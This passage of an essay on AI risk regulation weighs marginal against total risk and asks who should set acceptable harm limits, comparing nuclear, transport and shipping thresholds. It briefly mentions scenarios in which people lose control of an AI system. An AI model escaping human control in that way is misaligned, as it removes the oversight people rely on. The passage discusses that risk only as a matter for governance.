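Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge whether a particular safeguard is worth having. It can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, so a regulator or the companies together would also need to set a limit on total risk. The distinction between marginal and total risk matters less where no comparable risk existed before AI. Murray and colleagues note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the usual sense. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to cover the overall risk from its models, even when the models add little to the risk competitors have already created.

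### Who should set the limit

A company that sets its own limit on harm decides how much risk other people will bear for a product it profits from. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set such limits, although they want companies to start experimenting now.

The surveyed experts rejected limits set only by AI companies (−1.43) much more firmly than limits set only by governments (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, also considers it a matter for public discussion what balance of risks and benefits is acceptable. Some survey participants cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

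That is a better reason to exclude the public from the calculations than from the choice of limit. Working out which test score corresponds to a given number of deaths takes expertise, but deciding how many deaths are acceptable is not a technical question. The NRC divided the work roughly this way, with commissioners choosing the limit on deaths and staff doing the calculations.

Regulators have no settled method for choosing how much risk to accept. They can look at the risks people accept in everyday life, copy other industries, or compare costs with benefits. Limits in other industries differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.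 Shipping regulators have tried to compare costs with benefits by calculating the economic value aviation produces per death and applying the same ratio to ships. They measured the benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of what AI might contribute to science.

The choice is harder for AI because its risks cross borders. The NRC could limit the risk to people within 10 miles of an American nuclear plant, and those people could vote for the government that appointed its commissioners. AI companies sell their models worldwide, so officials in Brussels or Sacramento who set a limit would also be deciding how much risk people in Lagos have to bear.
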